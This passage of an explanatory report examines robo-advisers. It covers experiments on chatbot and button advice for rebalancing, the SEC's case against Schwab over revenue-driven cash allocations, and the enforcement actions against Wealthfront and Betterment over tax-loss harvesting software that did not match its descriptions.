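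In the first experiment, in a laboratory in Karlsruhe, 97 of the 195 participants could ask a chatbot called Charles what to do, and 77 of them did so at least once. The group with the chatbot took 23% of its opportunities to sell at a loss, compared with 14% for the group without it, and earned about €0.17 more.

The second experiment, run online from Munich, compared Charles with a plain button that gave the same advice. About 88% of participants used the button at least once, but only 68% asked Charles for advice. Back and colleagues suggest that asking something humanlike for help may feel like giving up control. The two groups sold losing investments at about the same rate.

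These results show that people can get help with a sale they would otherwise put off, if they ask for it. They provide little evidence on whether rebalancing is a good idea. In this market, investors profited by selling losers and buying winners, which is close to the opposite of what an Amundi alert proposes.

People may also resist advice that contradicts a choice they have already made. Italy's markets regulator, CONSOB, published a laboratory experiment with 178 students in Rome (Alemanni, Angelovski and colleagues, 2020, *Do investors rely on robots?*). Each student picked one of six portfolios, answered a risk questionnaire, received a recommendation, and picked again. A human adviser delivered the recommendation to 116 of them without answering questions, and a computer delivered it to the other 62.

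Students mostly followed advice that matched their first choice, whoever gave it. Alemanni and colleagues suggest that people favor information that confirms what they already think, but these students could also follow the advice by doing nothing. The more useful result is that students whose first choice differed from the advice were more willing to change their minds for a human than for a computer. An investor who gets an alert in a falling market is also being advised to do something she hasn't chosen to do, and the advice comes from software.

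Outside the laboratory, Loos and colleagues studied German bank clients who accepted a proposal from the software. The share of index funds in their portfolios rose by about 21 percentage points, from an average of 12%, and the share of their stock investments in German companies fell by 10 points, from 35%. The money they managed without the software also became a little better diversified, so some of them may have learned from its proposals. These changes were generally larger for people who had been investing on their own than for those who had used a human adviser.

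### Control, delay and attention

Software can leave the trading to the client, trade once she approves, or trade unless she stops it. The table compares the evidence, but the percentages are only a rough guide because the people and markets differed so much.

| | Advises | Acts after approval | Acts unless stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| For a trade to happen, the client must | Make it herself | Approve it | Do nothing |
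| If she ignores the message | Her portfolio drifts | Her portfolio drifts | The software trades |
| How often people rebalanced | 40% of weeks (SOFT-ROBO) | 44% of alerts (France) | 90% of weeks (HARD-ROBO) |
| Source of the evidence | Online experiment | Real savings | Online experiment |

Leaving the decision to people cost French savers about 0.05% a year. In the experiment, the gap between SOFT-ROBO and HARD-ROBO was £2.82 on a £50 stake over ten weeks, or almost 6%. The loss was probably larger in the experiment because portfolios there drifted further when their owners did nothing.

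The software recommended £38 in cash, £6 in B and £6 in C to a participant with moderate risk tolerance. If the first outcome came up, she would have £34.20 in cash, £16.80 in B and £0.60 in C. Her share in B would rise from 12% to 33%, and B loses 90% of its value in two of every three weeks. By contrast, a French saver with 22% in stocks would still have about 16% in stocks after they fell by 30%, so she can ignore several alerts without much harm.

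Requiring approval does little harm to a cautious portfolio of ordinary funds, where a late trade is nearly as good as a prompt one. It would probably do much more harm to a strategy like Scalable Capital's, which depended on selling before prices fell further. If subscribers there had approved trades as rarely as the French savers did in falling markets, the risk limit would have had almost no effect.

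Approval lets savers find out about each trade before it happens and refuse it. Betterment's direct clients could do neither with the trading halt in 2016. It is less clear how much savers check the proposals. French subscribers accepted most of the proposals they acted on, but the data don't show whether they thought about them first or just clicked a button to clear an email. Savers get about one alert a year, so they have time to think. They would probably pay less attention to daily requests.

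Clients can keep paying attention when trading is automatic, as the HARD-ROBO visits show. But those participants had more control than most clients of commercial services. They got a reminder every week and could replace that week's portfolio with one of their own. The reminders and the easy override may explain much of their interest, which might have faded if the study had lasted longer than ten weeks.

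People's tendency to accept defaults can also harm them. In HARD-ROBO, the software's portfolio was right by construction, so leaving it alone helped people. Wealthfront relied on the same inertia to move clients into its Risk Parity Fund. Treating silence as permission is more reasonable for a rebalancing trade, which only restores a portfolio that the client has already accepted.

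## Schwab Intelligent Portfolios: a cash share set to earn revenue

Approving each trade, as the French savers did, protects a client only if the underlying portfolio is good. In March 2015 the US brokerage Charles Schwab opened Schwab Intelligent Portfolios, an automated portfolio manager with no advisory fee. It kept between 6% and 29.4% of a client's money in cash, depending on the portfolio. In a settled order of June 13, 2022, the SEC found that Schwab had chosen those percentages to earn revenue and had given clients a different explanation.

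### How the free service made money

The software moved each client's cash into deposits at Schwab Bank, which has the same parent company as the brokerage. The bank lent the money out and kept the difference between the interest it earned and the interest it paid clients, according to the SEC's *Schwab Subsidiaries Misled Robo-Adviser Clients about Absence of Hidden Fees* (2022). By November 2018 that difference totaled almost $46 million, according to Seward & Kissel's summary of the order.

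Suppose a client has $10,000 in the service, with 12.5% in cash. If the bank pays her 0.1% on that $1,250 and lends it at 2%, it keeps $23.75 a year. A manager charging a 0.25% advisory fee would take $25 a year from the same account, but the fee would appear on her statement, unlike Schwab's revenue from the cash.

Schwab's management wanted the portfolios to hold at least 12.5% in cash on average. It set a cash share for each portfolio, from 6% to 29.4%, with the most cash in the most cautious ones. These shares came from minimum revenue targets for the bank, according to the SEC's findings as LexBlog summarizes them. The team that built the portfolios received the shares from management and only then applied its own methods.

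### A revenue target inside an optimizer

Firms that follow Markowitz's portfolio theory often use a program called an optimizer to find the best mix of assets that meets certain conditions, called constraints. Many constraints protect the client, such as a ban on borrowing or a cap on how much can go into one fund. Schwab's constraint fixed the cash share, so the team could only decide how to divide the rest.

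An example with invented returns shows the effect. Suppose stocks are expected to beat cash by 6 percentage points a year and bonds by 2. As in the risk parity example, stocks have a volatility of 16% and bonds 5%, and the two move independently. Both portfolios below carry the same risk.

| | Cash share left free | Cash share fixed at 12.5% |
|---|---|---|
| Stocks | 60.0% | 60.7% |
| Bonds | 40.0% | 26.8% |
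| Cash | 0% | 12.5% |
| Volatility | 9.8% | 9.8% |
| Expected return above cash | 4.40% | 4.18% |

With these figures, the best mix at that level of risk is 60% stocks and 40% bonds, with no cash. Requiring a fixed cash share takes money mostly out of bonds. The optimizer then adds some stocks to restore the risk level, which recovers a little of the lost return. The client still loses about 0.22 percentage points of return a year, or $22 on $10,000, with no reduction in risk.

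The program gives no warning that this has happened. It finds the best portfolio that meets the constraints, so Schwab could accurately say that an optimizer produced the result.

Cash can still be a good choice for a very cautious client. With the same figures, an optimizer with no cash constraint would put about 30% in cash for a client who wanted a volatility of 3.7%, close to Schwab's highest figure of 29.4%. The percentage alone therefore doesn't show whether a large cash share is good advice or a source of revenue.

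### What the cash cost

Investors call the return they lose by holding cash "cash drag". It works like a hidden fee:

*hidden cost = cash share × (return on the assets the cash replaced − return on cash)*

With 12.5% in cash and a gap of 2 percentage points, the cost is 0.125 × 2% = 0.25% a year, the same as Wealthfront's standard fee. The table applies the formula to Schwab's lowest, minimum average and highest cash shares.

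| Cash share | Gap of 1 point | Gap of 2 points | Gap of 3 points | Gap that equals a 0.25% fee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6% | 0.06% | 0.12% | 0.18% | 4.2 points |
| 12.5% | 0.13% | 0.25% | 0.38% | 2 points |
| 29.4% | 0.29% | 0.59% | 0.88% | 0.85 points |

If the gap between the return on cash and the return on the investments it replaces were the same for everyone, the most cautious clients would give up almost five times as much as the most adventurous ones. The difference was probably smaller in practice, because cash in a cautious portfolio mostly replaces short-term bonds, which don't return much more than cash.

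Critics and Schwab disagreed mainly about how much return clients gave up by holding cash. When the service opened, Wealthfront's chief executive, Adam Nash, argued that a 25-year-old who earned $65,000 and saved 10% of it could lose $138,000 by retirement from a 6% cash share, as InvestmentNews' *Wealthfront CEO accuses Schwab of deceiving investors with 'free' new robo* reported. The Finance Buff's *Schwab Intelligent Portfolios The True Cost of a Cash Drag* pointed out that this estimate holds only if the cash would otherwise have gone into the rest of the portfolio, most of it stocks. If the cash replaced safe bonds, the loss would be much smaller.

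Kashner (2015), in *Cash Not King In Robo Portfolios*, tried to settle the dispute by assuming that the cash replaced bonds. The bonds in a comparable Wealthfront portfolio yielded 3.21%, and Schwab's sample portfolio with 60% in stocks held 10.5% in cash, so the cash cost investors about 0.33% a year. She put the cost for most investors at between 0.20% and 0.40%, well below the 0.75% that the brokerage Raymond James had estimated. Her figure is slightly too high because she counted cash as earning nothing and ignored the extra risk of the bonds.

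David Koenig, a vice president at one of the subsidiaries that the SEC later charged, replied for Schwab in InvestmentNews' *Charles Schwab makes its case for using cash in its automated portfolios* (2015). He compared cash with a fund of Treasury bonds that mature in under a year. Schwab expected the bonds to return 0.19 percentage points more than cash, or 0.04 points more after the fund's 0.15% cost. He then assumed that the portfolio with the Treasury fund paid a 0.25% advisory fee on all its assets, which put Schwab's portfolio ahead by about 0.25%.

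He was right that cash is steadier. From 1990 to 2014, Treasuries of this kind lost money in 32 months, while cash never did. But his result comes almost entirely from the fee he added and his assumption that rivals would hold as much in near-cash as Schwab held in cash. The Wealthfront portfolio Kashner checked held only 0.2% in cash, just enough to cover the firm's fees.

Unlike a fee, a cash allocation can sometimes raise a client's return. If bonds lose 10% in a year when cash pays 1%, a client with 12.5% in cash instead of bonds ends up about 1.4 percentage points ahead. That makes cash reasonable to hold, but an investor should expect it to lower her return in most years.

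### What Schwab told clients

Schwab's first brochure for the service, filed before it opened, admitted that the firm had a conflict of interest over the cash. On February 18, 2015, critical articles appeared. One was by Shidler (2015), in *Schwab tells the SEC its robo-advisor has a 30 basis-point fee*, whose subheading told readers that as much as 30% of clients' assets would go to Schwab Bank. (A basis point is a hundredth of a percentage point, so 30 of them make 0.30%.)

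Early on February 20, someone signing as "Schwab Spokesperson" replied in the comments on her article, suggesting that 30% in cash was reasonable for a 43-year-old who was saving for a child's college costs and would need the money in a few years. A second comment called 30% the extreme, not the norm. Both points were fair, but neither explained how Schwab had set its percentages.

Schwab rewrote the brochure within two days of the articles. The new version said that Schwab set the cash share using a "disciplined portfolio construction methodology" that considered the client's goal, time frame and risk tolerance. According to the SEC, this was false because management had fixed the cash share before the methodology was applied. The brochure also said that the cash "can affect both the risk profile and the performance of a portfolio", wording that doesn't specify whether the effect is good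 or bad. The SEC objected to this statement because Schwab's own data showed that the cash would lower returns under most market conditions.

The service opened on March 9. Charles Schwab announced a national advertising campaign that would start the next day, and promoted the service's "sophisticated computer algorithms" and lack of advisory fees. Some advertisements also promised no hidden fees, a claim cited in the headline of ThinkAdvisor's *SEC Slams Schwab for 186M Over Misleading No Hidden Fee Ads, Filings* (2022). The claim about advisory fees was literally true, but the promise of no hidden fees is much harder to defend because the cash share existed to replace the revenue from a fee.

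Schwab's internal studies showed that under most market conditions the cash would lower clients' returns without lowering their risk, as in the optimizer example above. This undercuts Schwab's main defense, that cash lowers returns only because it lowers risk. One study compared the portfolios with competing services and found that Schwab's would have beaten only one of them. A portfolio with no fee can beat a similar one that charges a fee only if the fee is larger than the cash drag, so Schwab had reason to know that its clients were paying at least as much as most of its rivals' clients.

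Gurbir Grewal, who ran the SEC's enforcement division, said the amount of cash "was decided by how much money the company wanted to make". Schwab never admitted this, and the public knows about the studies only from the SEC's account of them.

### The settlement

Three Schwab subsidiaries settled the case for $186.5 million, which the SEC rounded to $187 million. Of this, $135 million was a civil penalty, nearly three times the almost $46 million that the bank had earned. The other $52 million or so was disgorgement (profits a firm has to give up) plus interest, which is roughly the bank's earnings with several years' interest added.

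The money went into a fund for affected clients. The SEC also censured the subsidiaries and required an independent consultant to review how Schwab described and advertised the service.

The settlement would roughly cover what clients lost if the gap was 2 points, but would fall well short if it was 3 or more. *Schwab Intelligent Portfolios Review*, from a site that earns commissions on some of the services it covers, cites $30.6 billion as the last figure Schwab published for its automated advice business, in early 2018. If assets grew steadily from zero to that level and stayed there until November 2018, a cost of 0.25% a year comes to about $165 million. The $30.6 billion may include other services, which would make the loss estimate too high.

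The SEC found that the two subsidiaries that wrote the brochures had violated sections of the Investment Advisers Act that prohibit misleading clients, and that the brokerage had violated the rule against misleading advertisements. It found that all three had also broken the rule that requires firms to keep adequate compliance policies. These provisions don't require the SEC to prove that a firm meant to deceive anyone, although Grewal called the conduct "egregious". The SEC did not find that Schwab had broken the law by holding so much cash.

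In *Schwab Statement on Settlement With SEC Related to 2015-2018 Disclosures* (2022), Charles Schwab said it had fixed the problems years earlier and added that "we do not hide the fact that our firm generates revenue". It said it was proud of a product that lets investors avoid an advisory fee in return for letting Schwab hold some of their money in cash.

This describes the bargain clearly, and plenty of clients might have accepted it. If the cash earned 2 percentage points less than it could have elsewhere, someone with $5,000 and a 6% cash share would have lost about $6 a year. A 0.25% fee would have cost her $12.50. But to make that comparison, she had to know that the cash was the price of the service, and the brochure described it as part of the advice.

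### The class action

Lauren Barbiero and two other clients also filed a class action in September 2021, claiming that the excess cash had cost investors as much as $500 million in market gains, according to InvestmentNews. Judge Phyllis Hamilton, of the federal court in Northern California, dismissed the case on June 7, 2022, six days before the SEC announced its settlement.

The plaintiffs appealed and lost. In *Lauren Barbiero v. Charles Schwab Investment Advisory, Inc* (2023), three Ninth Circuit judges agreed that the federal Securities Litigation Uniform Standards Act of 1998 barred the suit. The act blocks large class actions that rely on state law and allege deception in connection with buying or selling nationally traded securities.

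The plaintiffs argued that their case was about cash, which isn't a covered security. The judges answered that a Schwab account could hold only cash and covered securities, so a complaint about too much cash was also a complaint that Schwab should have traded the securities differently. They also rejected the argument that Schwab, not the plaintiffs, had done the trading, because in their view the complaint showed that clients controlled what Schwab bought and sold for them.

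That may be right as a matter of law, since Schwab traded as the clients' agent, but clients had no practical way to tell it to hold less cash and more bonds. The suit failed before either court decided whether the cash shares were fair or how much they had cost. The ruling is unpublished, so it sets no precedent. Only the SEC's case has produced findings on the facts.

### Why watching the trades would not have helped

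A client could easily see on her dashboard that she held cash, and she could have learned that 12.5% was unusual by comparing her portfolio with a competitor's. Journalists had worked this out from Schwab's filings alone before the service opened, as in InvestmentNews' *Schwab 'robo-adviser' bets big on cash and 'smart' beta* (2015).

A client could check that the software kept her cash at its target, but she could not see why the target was so high. Suppose her target is 12.5% and she deposits $10,000. The software buys $8,750 of ETFs and leaves $1,250 in cash. If the ETFs then rise by 10%, her account is worth $10,875 and cash falls to 11.5% of it. The software sells $109 of ETFs to bring cash back to 12.5%.

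If Schwab's analysts had sincerely believed that 12.5% was best for her, the software would have made the same sale. This is true of every trade in the account, because the trades depend only on the target and market prices. The trading record therefore can't show whether Schwab chose the target for the client's benefit or the bank's. The evidence was inside the firm, in management's revenue targets, the order in which the team had built the portfolios, and the internal studies.

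Approving each trade in advance, as Amundi's savers do, would have been no better. She would have seen a proposal to sell $109 of ETFs after their prices rose, which any sensible rebalancing program would also propose.

She couldn't easily fix the problem even if she suspected it. Kashner pointed out in 2015 that when a client withdraws cash, the software replenishes it. If the client with $10,000 withdraws $1,000, she has $9,000 left, with $250 of it in cash. Her cash target is now $1,125, so the software sells $875 of her ETFs, possibly creating a tax bill, and puts the money back in the bank. She has withdrawn $1,000 but reduced her cash by only $125. Kashner advised keeping emergency savings elsewhere, which means a client would hold cash both inside and outside the account.

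Her remaining options were to choose a riskier portfolio, which would have had less cash but more stocks than she wanted, or to leave.

### Cash and fees in 2026

Schwab still charges no advisory fee and keeps part of every client's portfolio in cash. The service's current web page, *Schwab Intelligent Portfolios*, lists sample portfolios with 6.9% in cash for an aggressive 30-year-old, 10.5% for a father saving for college, and 15% for a cautious retiree. Kashner used the same 10.5% figure for a portfolio similar to the father's in 2015.

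The interest rate on that cash now follows the yield of a Schwab money market fund and was 3.21% from June 1, 2026, according to Charles Schwab's *Schwab Intelligent Portfolios Sweep Program*. (The bond yield in Kashner's estimate is also 3.21%, by coincidence.) If the cash replaces bonds that return 4.5%, it costs the father about 0.14% a year and the retiree 0.19%. The father's cash would cost as much as a 0.25% fee if it replaced assets that return about 5.6%. For most clients, the service is probably cheaper than Wealthfront or Betterment if the cash replaces bonds. But the 30-year-old has only 3.1% of her portfolio in bonds, so some of her cash has probably replaced stocks.

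The research firm Backend Benchmarking tracks an actual account with 60% in stocks and compares it with a benchmark that includes a 0.30% fee. The review site reports that the account trailed the benchmark by 0.77 points, presumably per year, over the eight years to March 2026, though it was 1.90 points ahead in the final year. The cash may explain part of the shortfall, but the account also held more foreign stocks than usual, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the cash.

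Schwab's disclosures have changed more than the product. According to the same site, Schwab's brochure of June 30, 2026, states that the program "is not free of charge" and that clients of similar programs might expect to pay 0.30% a year. In its *Schwab Intelligent Portfolios Sweep Program General Terms and Conditions* (2024), Schwab explains that the cash share is usually higher than in similar strategies because clients pay no fee, and that "Schwab has a conflict in determining the percentage of your assets" held in cash.

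InvestmentNews' *As Schwab shutters hybrid robo* (2025) reported that Schwab decided in December 2025 to close the version of the service that charged explicit fees. That version cost $300 to join and $30 a month, and included access to human advisers. The remaining version requires clients to hold cash at Schwab Bank, and the bank deposit is the only option for those who want to preserve their capital.

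## Tax-loss harvesting at Wealthfront and Betterment: software that differed from its description

The tax-loss harvesting software at Wealthfront and Betterment did not work the way the firms told clients it did. In the Schwab case, by contrast, the software followed its instructions, and the fault lay in how the firm had chosen them. Tax-loss harvesting software sells investments that have fallen in value so that the client can deduct the loss from her taxes. The SEC settled with Wealthfront in December 2018 and with Betterment in April 2023.

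### How a loss saves tax

Suppose a client pays $10,000 for 100 shares of a US stock fund in a taxable account, and the shares fall from $100 to $80. The software sells them for $8,000 and immediately buys $8,000 of a very similar fund. She still owns nearly the same stocks, but she now has a $2,000 loss to report. If the loss offsets income taxed at 24%, she saves $480 this year.

The loss first offsets any gains she made by selling other investments. If any of it is left over, she can deduct up to $3,000 a year from other income, such as wages, and carry the rest into later years, according to the US Internal Revenue Service's *Topic no. 409, Capital gains and losses*.

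Much of the saving is only postponed tax. The replacement fund cost her $8,000, so if it climbs back to $10,000 and she sells it, she has a taxable gain of $2,000. She would have had no gain if she had kept the first fund. If she has held the replacement for more than a year, she would typically pay 15% on that gain, or $300. She ends up $180 ahead and has had the use of the $480 in the meantime. If she invested the $480 at 6% for ten years, she would be about $500 ahead after paying all the tax.

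If she sells within a year, she pays $480 in tax on the gain at her ordinary 24% rate, and the harvest leaves her no better off. Wealthfront (2026) makes the same point in its white paper on the service and puts the minimum useful horizon at about two years.

Firms promote the feature heavily because it can appear to cover their fees. Wealthfront estimates that the median client's tax benefit is 4.2 times her fee. That figure assumes she can use every loss, and the method the firm describes doesn't subtract the tax due later. For the client above, that method would count a benefit of $480 rather than $180.

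### The wash-sale rule

Under US tax rules, a client who sells an investment at a loss and buys the same or a "substantially identical" one within 30 days before or after the sale has made a wash sale and can't deduct the loss that year. The software therefore buys a similar fund instead. Wealthfront currently replaces a Vanguard fund of US stocks with an iShares fund that tracks a different index. The two funds' monthly returns have a correlation above 99%.

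A wash sale usually delays the deduction rather than eliminating it. In the IRS's *Case Study 1*, a taxpayer buys shares for $1,000, sells them for $750, and buys the same number back for $800 within 30 days. He can't deduct the $250 loss, but he adds it to the cost of the new shares, bringing it to $1,050 for tax purposes. This reduces the gain he reports when he sells them.

The result is worse if the investor makes the second purchase in an IRA, a tax-advantaged retirement account. According to Kiplinger's *The Wash Sale Rule*, the investor can then lose the deduction and can't add the loss to the cost of the new shares. The table shows the effect on the client with the $2,000 loss if the fund later returns to its old price and she sells.

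| What happens after the fall | Tax saved now | Extra tax when she sells | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|
| She keeps the original fund | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| The software harvests, and she sells after more than a year | $480 | $300 | +$180 |
| The software harvests, and she sells within a year | $480 | $480 | $0 |
| The software harvests, then buys the original fund back in the same account within 30 days | $0 | $0 | $0 |
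| The software harvests, and her IRA buys $8,000 of the original fund within 30 days | $0 | $300 | −$300 |

In the last case, she would have been better off without harvesting. Software that manages both accounts therefore has to check each against the other.

An automated manager can easily cause a wash sale by accident, because it buys funds for reasons unrelated to tax. Suppose the client makes a deposit ten days after the harvest, and the software uses $800 of it to buy 10 shares of the original stock fund at $80. She can't yet deduct the $200 loss on 10 of the 100 shares sold in the harvest, which reduces this year's tax saving by $48. If she instead raises her risk score, and the software moves $2,000 from bonds into the original fund, it buys 25 shares and the saving falls by $120. Reinvested dividends have the same effect on a smaller scale.

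Rebalancing is the most awkward of these, because a fall in stocks prompts the software to harvest losses and buy more stocks. If stocks fall 20%, the client with $6,000 in stocks and $4,000 in bonds has a $1,200 loss to harvest and needs to buy $480 of stocks to rebalance. If the software sells her stock fund for $4,800 and then spends the $480 on the same fund, it has bought back a tenth of what it sold, and she can't yet deduct a tenth of the loss.

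The software can avoid nearly all of these wash sales by buying the replacement fund until the 30 days have passed. To do that, the rebalancing code needs a record of what the harvesting code has recently sold.

Withdrawals are harder to handle. If a client asks for cash a week after making a deposit, the software may have to sell older shares of a fund at a loss just after buying new shares of the same fund. That is also a wash sale, and the only way to prevent it may be to make the client wait. Wealthfront says in its help page *What is a “wash sale” and why does it matter?* that it generally places these trades immediately, which is surely what most clients would want.

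### Wealthfront's promise to monitor for wash sales

From October 2012 to mid-May 2016, Wealthfront told clients in a white paper that it monitored all the accounts it managed for them "to avoid any transactions that might trigger a wash sale". According to the SEC's *In the Matter of Wealthfront Advisers, LLC* (2018), the firm had not programmed its software to do that. Wash sales could occur, for example, when the software rebalanced a portfolio or carried out a client's instructions. At least 31% of the accounts in the tax-loss harvesting program had at least one wash sale during that period.

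Wealthfront replied that the wash sales had cost clients little. It told InvestmentNews (*SEC charges Wealthfront and second robo-adviser for false disclosures*) that they made up about 2.3% of the losses it harvested from 2014 to 2016, a figure that also appears in the SEC's order. By the firm's account, the average client harvested losses worth 5.67% of their portfolio a year instead of a possible 5.8%. On a $10,000 account, that is $567 instead of $580, a difference worth about $3 at a 24% tax rate. The client would probably get some of that back when they sold.

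The average includes the roughly two thirds of accounts that had no wash sales. If the other third were otherwise typical, they lost about 7% of their deductions, or about $10 in tax a year on $10,000. This estimate is rough because the two percentages cover different periods. The 2.3% figure leaves out the first 15 months of the service and includes more than seven months after the SEC says the false statement ended, so it may be too low for the period of the false statement. Even if the true figure was several times higher, few clients lost much money.

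Still, the firm had described a safeguard that didn't exist and that anyone deciding whether to use the service would have cared about. The SEC also found that Wealthfront had no written procedure for checking that the white paper matched the software. That seems the more serious failing, because such a check would probably have turned up the false sentence within weeks.

Wealthfront paid a $250,000 penalty, which went to the US Treasury and not to clients. It also had to send every client a copy of the order within 30 days. The order also covered some marketing practices. Wealthfront had retweeted praise from its own employees and investors without disclosing their interest and, without the required disclosures, had paid bloggers about $97,000 for bringing in clients.

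The 2026 white paper still contains the sentence about monitoring, word for word. It may well be accurate now, since the SEC's finding covers only the years to 2016. But Wealthfront's help page *How do you harvest losses without triggering the Wash Sale rule?* states that the firm doesn't monitor its Stock Investing Accounts for wash sales, and its fine print describes monitoring of a spouse's account or an IRA as something clients may request. A client who read only the white paper would probably expect broader monitoring, and a wash sale can do the most harm in an IRA.

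On the same day in December 2018, the SEC reached an $80,000 settlement with Hedgeable, a small robo-adviser that managed about $81 million. Hedgeable had published comparisons of its clients' returns with those of two competitors, but it included fewer than 4% of its accounts, which had done better than average. It also used figures for the competitors that didn't come from their actual trading models. The two cases were the SEC's first enforcement actions against robo-advisers (SEC, 2018).

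### Betterment's missed harvests

Betterment's clients lost money mostly because its software didn't make trades that would have harvested tax losses. The SEC's *In the Matter of Betterment LLC* (2023) describes a software change, a restriction and two coding errors that each reduced harvesting for clients who had switched the feature on. In each case, the firm either didn't know or didn't tell them.

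Until January 2016, Betterment generally scanned every enrolled account for losses each trading day. That month, because of limits on how much it could trade in a day, it split clients into two groups and began scanning them on alternate trading days. It didn't study what this would cost clients or tell them about the change.

Suppose a client's fund cost $10,000, closes at $9,000 on Tuesday, and is back at $10,000 on Wednesday. If the software scans her account on Tuesday, it can harvest a $1,000 loss, worth $240 at a 24% tax rate, but if it scans only on Monday and Wednesday, it misses the loss. The delay sometimes helps, because the fund may fall further on Wednesday, but catching short dips is one of the main reasons to use software for this.

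Betterment continued to advertise daily scanning in some places until April 2019. One of its white papers included hypothetical results based on daily scanning. Each time the software harvested a loss, the client got an email saying that the feature "works hard for you automatically, every day".

The restriction dates from September 2017, when Betterment began offering portfolios designed by other firms alongside its own. A client could hold both kinds in the same account, and they sometimes used the same funds. The software ranked up to three similar ETFs for each type of investment. For example, if Betterment's portfolio held fund A with B as its replacement, and the other portfolio held B with A as its replacement, the software could harvest a loss in A for the first portfolio and then buy A for the second, causing a wash sale. Betterment therefore blocked harvesting in any type of investment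 where the rankings conflicted.

This was a reasonable precaution against wash sales, which Wealthfront had let happen while telling clients that it prevented them. But Betterment didn't tell clients that the precaution would reduce the harvesting they had signed up for, and one of its disclosures suggested that the feature would work as usual. In January 2019 the firm told the affected clients that choosing several portfolios could mean fewer harvests, but it didn't calculate what each of them had lost.

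Both coding errors switched harvesting off entirely for clients who had asked for it. One began in November 2015 and affected more than 600 joint trust accounts. Betterment learned about it in June 2018 when a client asked, and fixed it soon after. It didn't tell the other clients because it had wrongly concluded that the error hadn't cost them anything.

The other error began in April 2016, when two of Betterment's databases stopped exchanging information properly for at least 150 accounts. It lasted almost three years, until an outside adviser who used the platform asked about the level of harvesting in his clients' accounts. Betterment then emailed the affected clients that they might have missed some opportunities "in 2018" because of the error, although it knew that the problem went back much further. It paid some of them a total of about $28,600, which covered only 2018.

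The table gives the SEC's estimates of the damage. The averages are the losses divided by the number of accounts.

| Fault | Dates | Accounts that lost out | Tax benefits lost | Average per account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scanning every other day | January 2016 to April 2019 | About 25,000 | $1.9 million | $76 |
| Harvesting blocked for clients with two kinds of portfolio | September 2017 to January 2019 | At least 3,200 | $1 million | $310 |
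| Two coding errors | November 2015 to January 2019 | At least 700 | $1.1 million | $1,570 |

The coding errors affected the fewest people but cost each of them about 20 times as much as the scanning change. Betterment knew about the scanning change and the restriction because it had made them, but it learned of both coding errors only when someone outside the firm asked.

Betterment (2023) replied that the problems involved less than 1% of all the losses it had harvested since 2014, and that it expected the median payout to be under $100. Both are probably right, since most affected clients lost only a little through the scanning change. But a client whose account had a coding error got none of the harvesting she had asked for, however small the problem was across the firm.

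### Changing the contract without telling anyone

From March 2016 to February 2023, Betterment's contract let the firm change its terms without advance notice. Clients were supposed to check the website periodically for changes, which hardly anyone does.

On July 23, 2018, Betterment added a clause to its contract saying that it "makes no guarantees regarding the frequency and/or timing of tax loss harvests" and wouldn't be liable if it failed to harvest a particular loss. By then it had been scanning accounts every other day for two and a half years, and it had fixed the joint trust error only weeks earlier. The SEC doesn't say that these events prompted the clause. For the next nine months, the contract guaranteed no particular frequency while some of Betterment's marketing still promised daily scans.

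The SEC treated the lack of notice as a breach of Betterment's fiduciary duty. In March 2023 the firm changed the contract to require advance notice to clients of material changes. Wealthfront had given its clients two weeks to refuse the Risk Parity Fund, but Betterment's clients got no such chance when the firm changed the agreement itself.

Betterment's attempts to prevent such mismatches also took a long time to work. In July 2017 it adopted a policy requiring its chief compliance officer, or someone acting for that officer, to consider whether software changes called for new disclosures. The false statements about daily scanning continued for almost two years after that. The SEC partly blamed the firm's lack of adequate procedures for making sure that the compliance staff who reviewed disclosures talked to the engineers who wrote the code. The policy was also probably better at catching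 new changes than at finding one made 18 months earlier. In April 2021 Betterment added a yearly joint review of its disclosures by compliance staff and engineers, and guidance for engineers on when to consult the lawyers.

Betterment paid $9 million, more than twice what clients had lost, without admitting or denying the findings. The money went into a fund to repay clients' losses, with interest if there was enough, and anything the firm couldn't distribute was to go to the Treasury. The penalty was 36 times Wealthfront's, although the SEC found that Wealthfront had broken more provisions of the law. One difference is that the SEC put a dollar figure on the harm to Betterment's clients but not on the harm to Wealthfront's.

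Unlike Schwab, which earned money from its clients' cash, neither firm seems to have earned anything directly from these faults. They did benefit from advertising a better service than they provided, but carelessness explains the facts well enough.

### How common were such faults?

Wealthfront and Betterment were among the largest and best-funded firms in the business, so their smaller competitors were probably no more careful. The best evidence is a November 2021 alert in which SEC staff reported sending deficiency letters to nearly every firm they had examined. The law firm Dechert's *SEC Division of Examinations Issues Risk Alert Regarding Electronic Investment Advice* (2021) gives the details.

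Most of the firms had inadequate compliance programs. Their written policies often didn't cover whether the algorithms were performing as intended or whether rebalancing matched what the firm had told clients. Many didn't test whether their software's advice suited their clients' objectives. The staff warned that weak oversight raised the risk of coding, rebalancing and trading errors. They found advertising problems at more than half of the firms, and more than half used contract language limiting their liability in ways that might conflict with their fiduciary duty. Betterment's 2018 clause about missed harvests is similar.

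However, the alert names no firms and gives no count of coding errors or false descriptions. It is good evidence that many firms weren't checking, but only indirect evidence of how often a check would have found something. Mismatches could be much more common than enforcement cases, because a firm that doesn't test its software is unlikely to find its own errors.

The better firms tested their algorithms at least quarterly, often with people from outside the team that wrote the code, and produced exception reports that covered individual accounts as well as overall results. Most firms also limited who could change the code, a precaution against the kind of insider tampering later discovered at the hedge fund Two Sigma. The staff cited no firm with a sound compliance program for portfolio management problems, though those firms were probably more careful in general.

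Dechert thought some of the staff's expectations were too rigid because they assumed a degree of coordination between compliance, investment and software teams that was "not yet practicable". This is hard to accept, because several of the examined firms were already doing much of it, and Betterment had brought its engineers and compliance staff together for yearly reviews seven months before the alert. A firm that can't afford to check whether its software matches its brochure could instead promise less.

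Some descriptions of tax-loss harvesting do state its limits. Schwab's *Important Tax Loss Harvesting Limitations and Disclosures* describes a daily review that leads to a sale unless a restriction applies, such as one to avoid wash sales, so clients can tell that the software may not harvest every loss it detects. Schwab adds that it doesn't monitor what gains a client has to offset.

Practices can differ from documents anywhere, not only in software. In June 2026, SEC staff reported that some investment advisers were charging fees inconsistent with their agreements, for instance by applying the wrong rate, according to Proskauer's *SEC Division of Examinations Highlights Deficiencies in Advisers Management and Disclosure*. Software changes the scale of the problem because an automated failure may repeat many times before anyone notices it, as PLANADVISER pointed out in its report on the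 2021 alert.

### Why missing trades are harder to notice than wrong ones

Brokers report wash sales in Box 1g of Form 1099-B, the tax form that lists a client's sales for the year, and Wealthfront tells clients to expect the details there. Any Wealthfront client who found a wash sale on her form in 2015 and had read the white paper could have asked the firm to explain, though few people would have connected the two.

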